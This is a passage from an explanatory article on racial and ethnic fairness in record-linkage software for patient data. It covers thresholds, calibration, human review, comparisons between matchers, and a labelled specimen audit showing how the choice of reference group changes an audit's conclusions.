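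Moslemi and Milani measure the loss in performance by the area under the curve for all pairs together, which fell by about 1 point at most. That doesn't show which group's results got worse. Calibration doesn't change the order of pairs within a group, apart from near-ties, so a single threshold on the new scores makes the same decisions as a separate threshold for each group on the old ones. Within any one group, calibration can therefore reduce missed matches only by adding false ones, or the reverse. Most of the tests compared kinds of product or publication, such as printers with other goods, so they are weak evidence about ethnic groups.

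### Separate thresholds and the law

In the earlier example of two groups whose scores differed by 10 points, raising group B's threshold from 80 to 90 gives both groups the same rates of false matches and missed matches. White people's results don't change. Group B has a tenth as many false matches as before but twice as many missed matches, which may be worthwhile for a police search but not for a hospital.

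Both error rates could be equalised only because the scores were equally informative for the two groups. Suppose instead that, at equal false match rates, the system misses 2% of matches for white people and 6% for group B. No pair of thresholds will then equalise both errors. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines a well-known method that solves this by making some decisions at random. In this example, the method would have to level down deliberately by rejecting roughly 4% of white people's correct matches at random.

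Thresholds, calibration and weights that vary by ethnicity treat two otherwise identical pairs of records differently because of race. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races on employment tests. US courts apply their strictest test when government agencies classify people by race. In Britain, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, which a defendant can rarely justify. It is uncertain how courts would apply these rules to a threshold for linking patients' records.

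Group-specific thresholds also create practical problems. The system needs a rule for pairs of records from different groups, and people with the wrong group label get the wrong threshold.

Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure the variance, but the software that corrects it by adjusting the bids receives only the latest variance and a numerical summary of each user. That summary may still reveal race indirectly. A hospital could similarly use ethnicity to find a problem and then fix it without using ethnicity, for example by changing a blocking rule that fails when clerks swap first names and surnames.

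### Sending doubtful pairs to people

With human review, software accepts the highest scores, rejects the lowest and sends the rest to staff. Suppose that 4% of white people's true matches and 10% of group B's get middle scores, that software alone would reject all of these, and that reviewers recognise 92% of the white matches and 80% of group B's. Review then cuts the missed match rate from 4% to 0.3% for white people and from 10% to 2% for group B. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 1.7, but group B's rate rises from 2.5 to 6 times the white rate, so an auditor who reported only the ratio would call the review a failure.

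The reviewers' lower success with group B is realistic, because reviewers in the Texas test were too cautious with Hispanic people's records. Reviewers can also accept false matches, so an auditor should count both kinds of error before and after the review. If group B has more pairs in the queue, its members will also wait longer for a decision.

### Changing the software

An organisation can also replace the matcher. Shahbazi and colleagues tested 13 matchers on eight data sets, using the 20-point standard of unfairness described earlier. One matcher applied fixed rules, seven used older machine-learning methods and five used neural networks. No matcher was unfair on every data set or by every measure.

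Neural matchers were generally more accurate on long or messy text, while the older methods were generally more accurate on tidy fields such as names. The table shows missed-match rates for the academics in China and Germany.

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Five neural matchers | 22–60% | 10–30% |
| Five older matchers | 1–5% | 1–13% |
| Linear regression | 67% | 77% |

Every neural matcher missed more of the Chinese academics than of the Germans, while most of the older matchers missed more of the Germans. An auditor who always used the German group as the reference, believing it was the advantaged one, would find negative gaps for most of the older matchers.

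Neural and older matchers also failed for different reasons. Some neural matchers combine all the fields into one piece of text. One of them matched a passenger called James Brown to a Samanthai Browne on the imitation no-fly list. Older matchers can give too much weight to a field that is usually informative. One matched two journal articles by different authors because both were titled "guest editorial".

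A standard based only on gaps between groups can count a system as fair even if it fails every group. The linear regression matcher, for example, counted as fair on shoe listings, where it found no true matches for any brand.

Shahbazi and colleagues recommend using separate test data to choose the best matcher for each group. They didn't try this, and it would again require knowing each person's group when matching. They also advise trying several thresholds and keeping the fairest or most accurate. The auditor should then test the chosen threshold on new data, because the best of several results is partly luck. The matchers they tested are several years old. The 2026 audits in North Carolina and Indiana used larger sets of records about people but compared far fewer methods.

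### A specimen report

Harron and colleagues want the organisations that link data to publish error rates whenever they release linked data. The example below adds false matches and patients with no recorded ethnicity to the earlier invented audit with groups B, C and D. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Group | True matches | Missed | Missed match rate | Searches | False matches | False match rate |
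|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 320 | 4.0% (3.6–4.5) | 12,000 | 12 | 0.10% (0.06–0.17) |
| B | 1,500 | 90 | 6.0% (4.9–7.3) | 2,500 | 10 | 0.40% (0.22–0.73) |
| C | 480 | 12 | 2.5% (1.4–4.3) | 1,000 | 6 | 0.60% (0.28–1.30) |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0% (0–16) | 50 | 0 | 0% (0–7) |
| Not recorded | 400 | 36 | 9.0% (6.6–12.2) | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% (0.21–1.17) |

The gaps belong in a second table, in percentage points with 95% margins.

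| Group | Missed matches, from white | Missed matches, from group C | False matches, from white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +1.5 ± 1.5 | 0 |
| B | +2.0 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 1.8 | +0.30 ± 0.25 |
| C | −1.5 ± 1.5 | 0 | +0.50 ± 0.48 |
| D | too few to compare | too few to compare | too few to compare |
| Not recorded | +5.0 ± 2.8 | +6.5 ± 3.1 | +0.40 ± 0.44 |

The tables need notes like these:

- The threshold is 80 on the supplier's scale. The hospital and the supplier agreed on it before seeing results by group.
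- The missed match rate is a share of true matches, including those that blocking discarded. The false match rate is a share of all searches, and each false match counts towards the group of the patient whose record staff were looking for.
- NHS numbers, hidden from the software, provided the true matches. Patients reported their own ethnicity.
- White patients are the main reference because their rate is the most precise. Group C is the alternative because it has the lowest missed match rate among groups with at least 200 true matches. White patients have the lowest false match rate among those groups, so both methods give the same reference for false matches.
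- The margins make no allowance for multiple comparisons.
- A missed match can hide a patient's allergies from a doctor, and a false match can show the doctor somebody else's.

The reason for choosing a reference group matters because white people are so often the default. Hawn Nelson and Zanti's *A Framework for Centering Racial Equity Throughout the Administrative Data Life Cycle* describes the work of a 15-person American group of officials, researchers and community organisers. The group listed default comparisons with white outcomes as a problematic practice and recommended using appropriate comparison groups instead.

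Readers can use the row for missing labels to test how much those labels could matter. If all 36 missed matches in that row belonged to white patients and the other 364 true matches to group B, the gap between the groups would be 0.4 points. If the 36 belonged to group B and the 364 to white patients, the gap would be 4.4 points. Group B has the higher measured rate in both cases. A second audit after any remedy should report the old rates beside the new ones.

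### Spotting a verdict that depends on the reference

A reader can test an audit's verdict by recalculating the gaps with another group as the reference. In the specimen, group B's missed match rate is 2 points above the white rate whichever group is the reference. But the claim that no labelled group is more than 2.5 points worse off is true if white patients are the reference and false if group C is. The same applies to the claim that white patients have no disparity, although the margin of error leaves some doubt about that one.

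An audit is suspect if it reports gaps without the error rates behind them, changes the reference group between the two kinds of error without explanation, or reports that a gap has closed without giving the reference group's rate before and after. It is also suspect if its only stated reason for using a reference group is that it was the software's default.

Sometimes a reader can recover a missing reference rate. If an audit gives both the difference and the ratio for the same group, then

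reference rate = difference ÷ (ratio − 1)

Group B's missed match rate is 2 percentage points higher than the white rate and 1.5 times as large, so the white rate must be 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4%. If the hospital promised to miss no more than 3% of any group's matches, it broke that promise to white patients as well as to group B.
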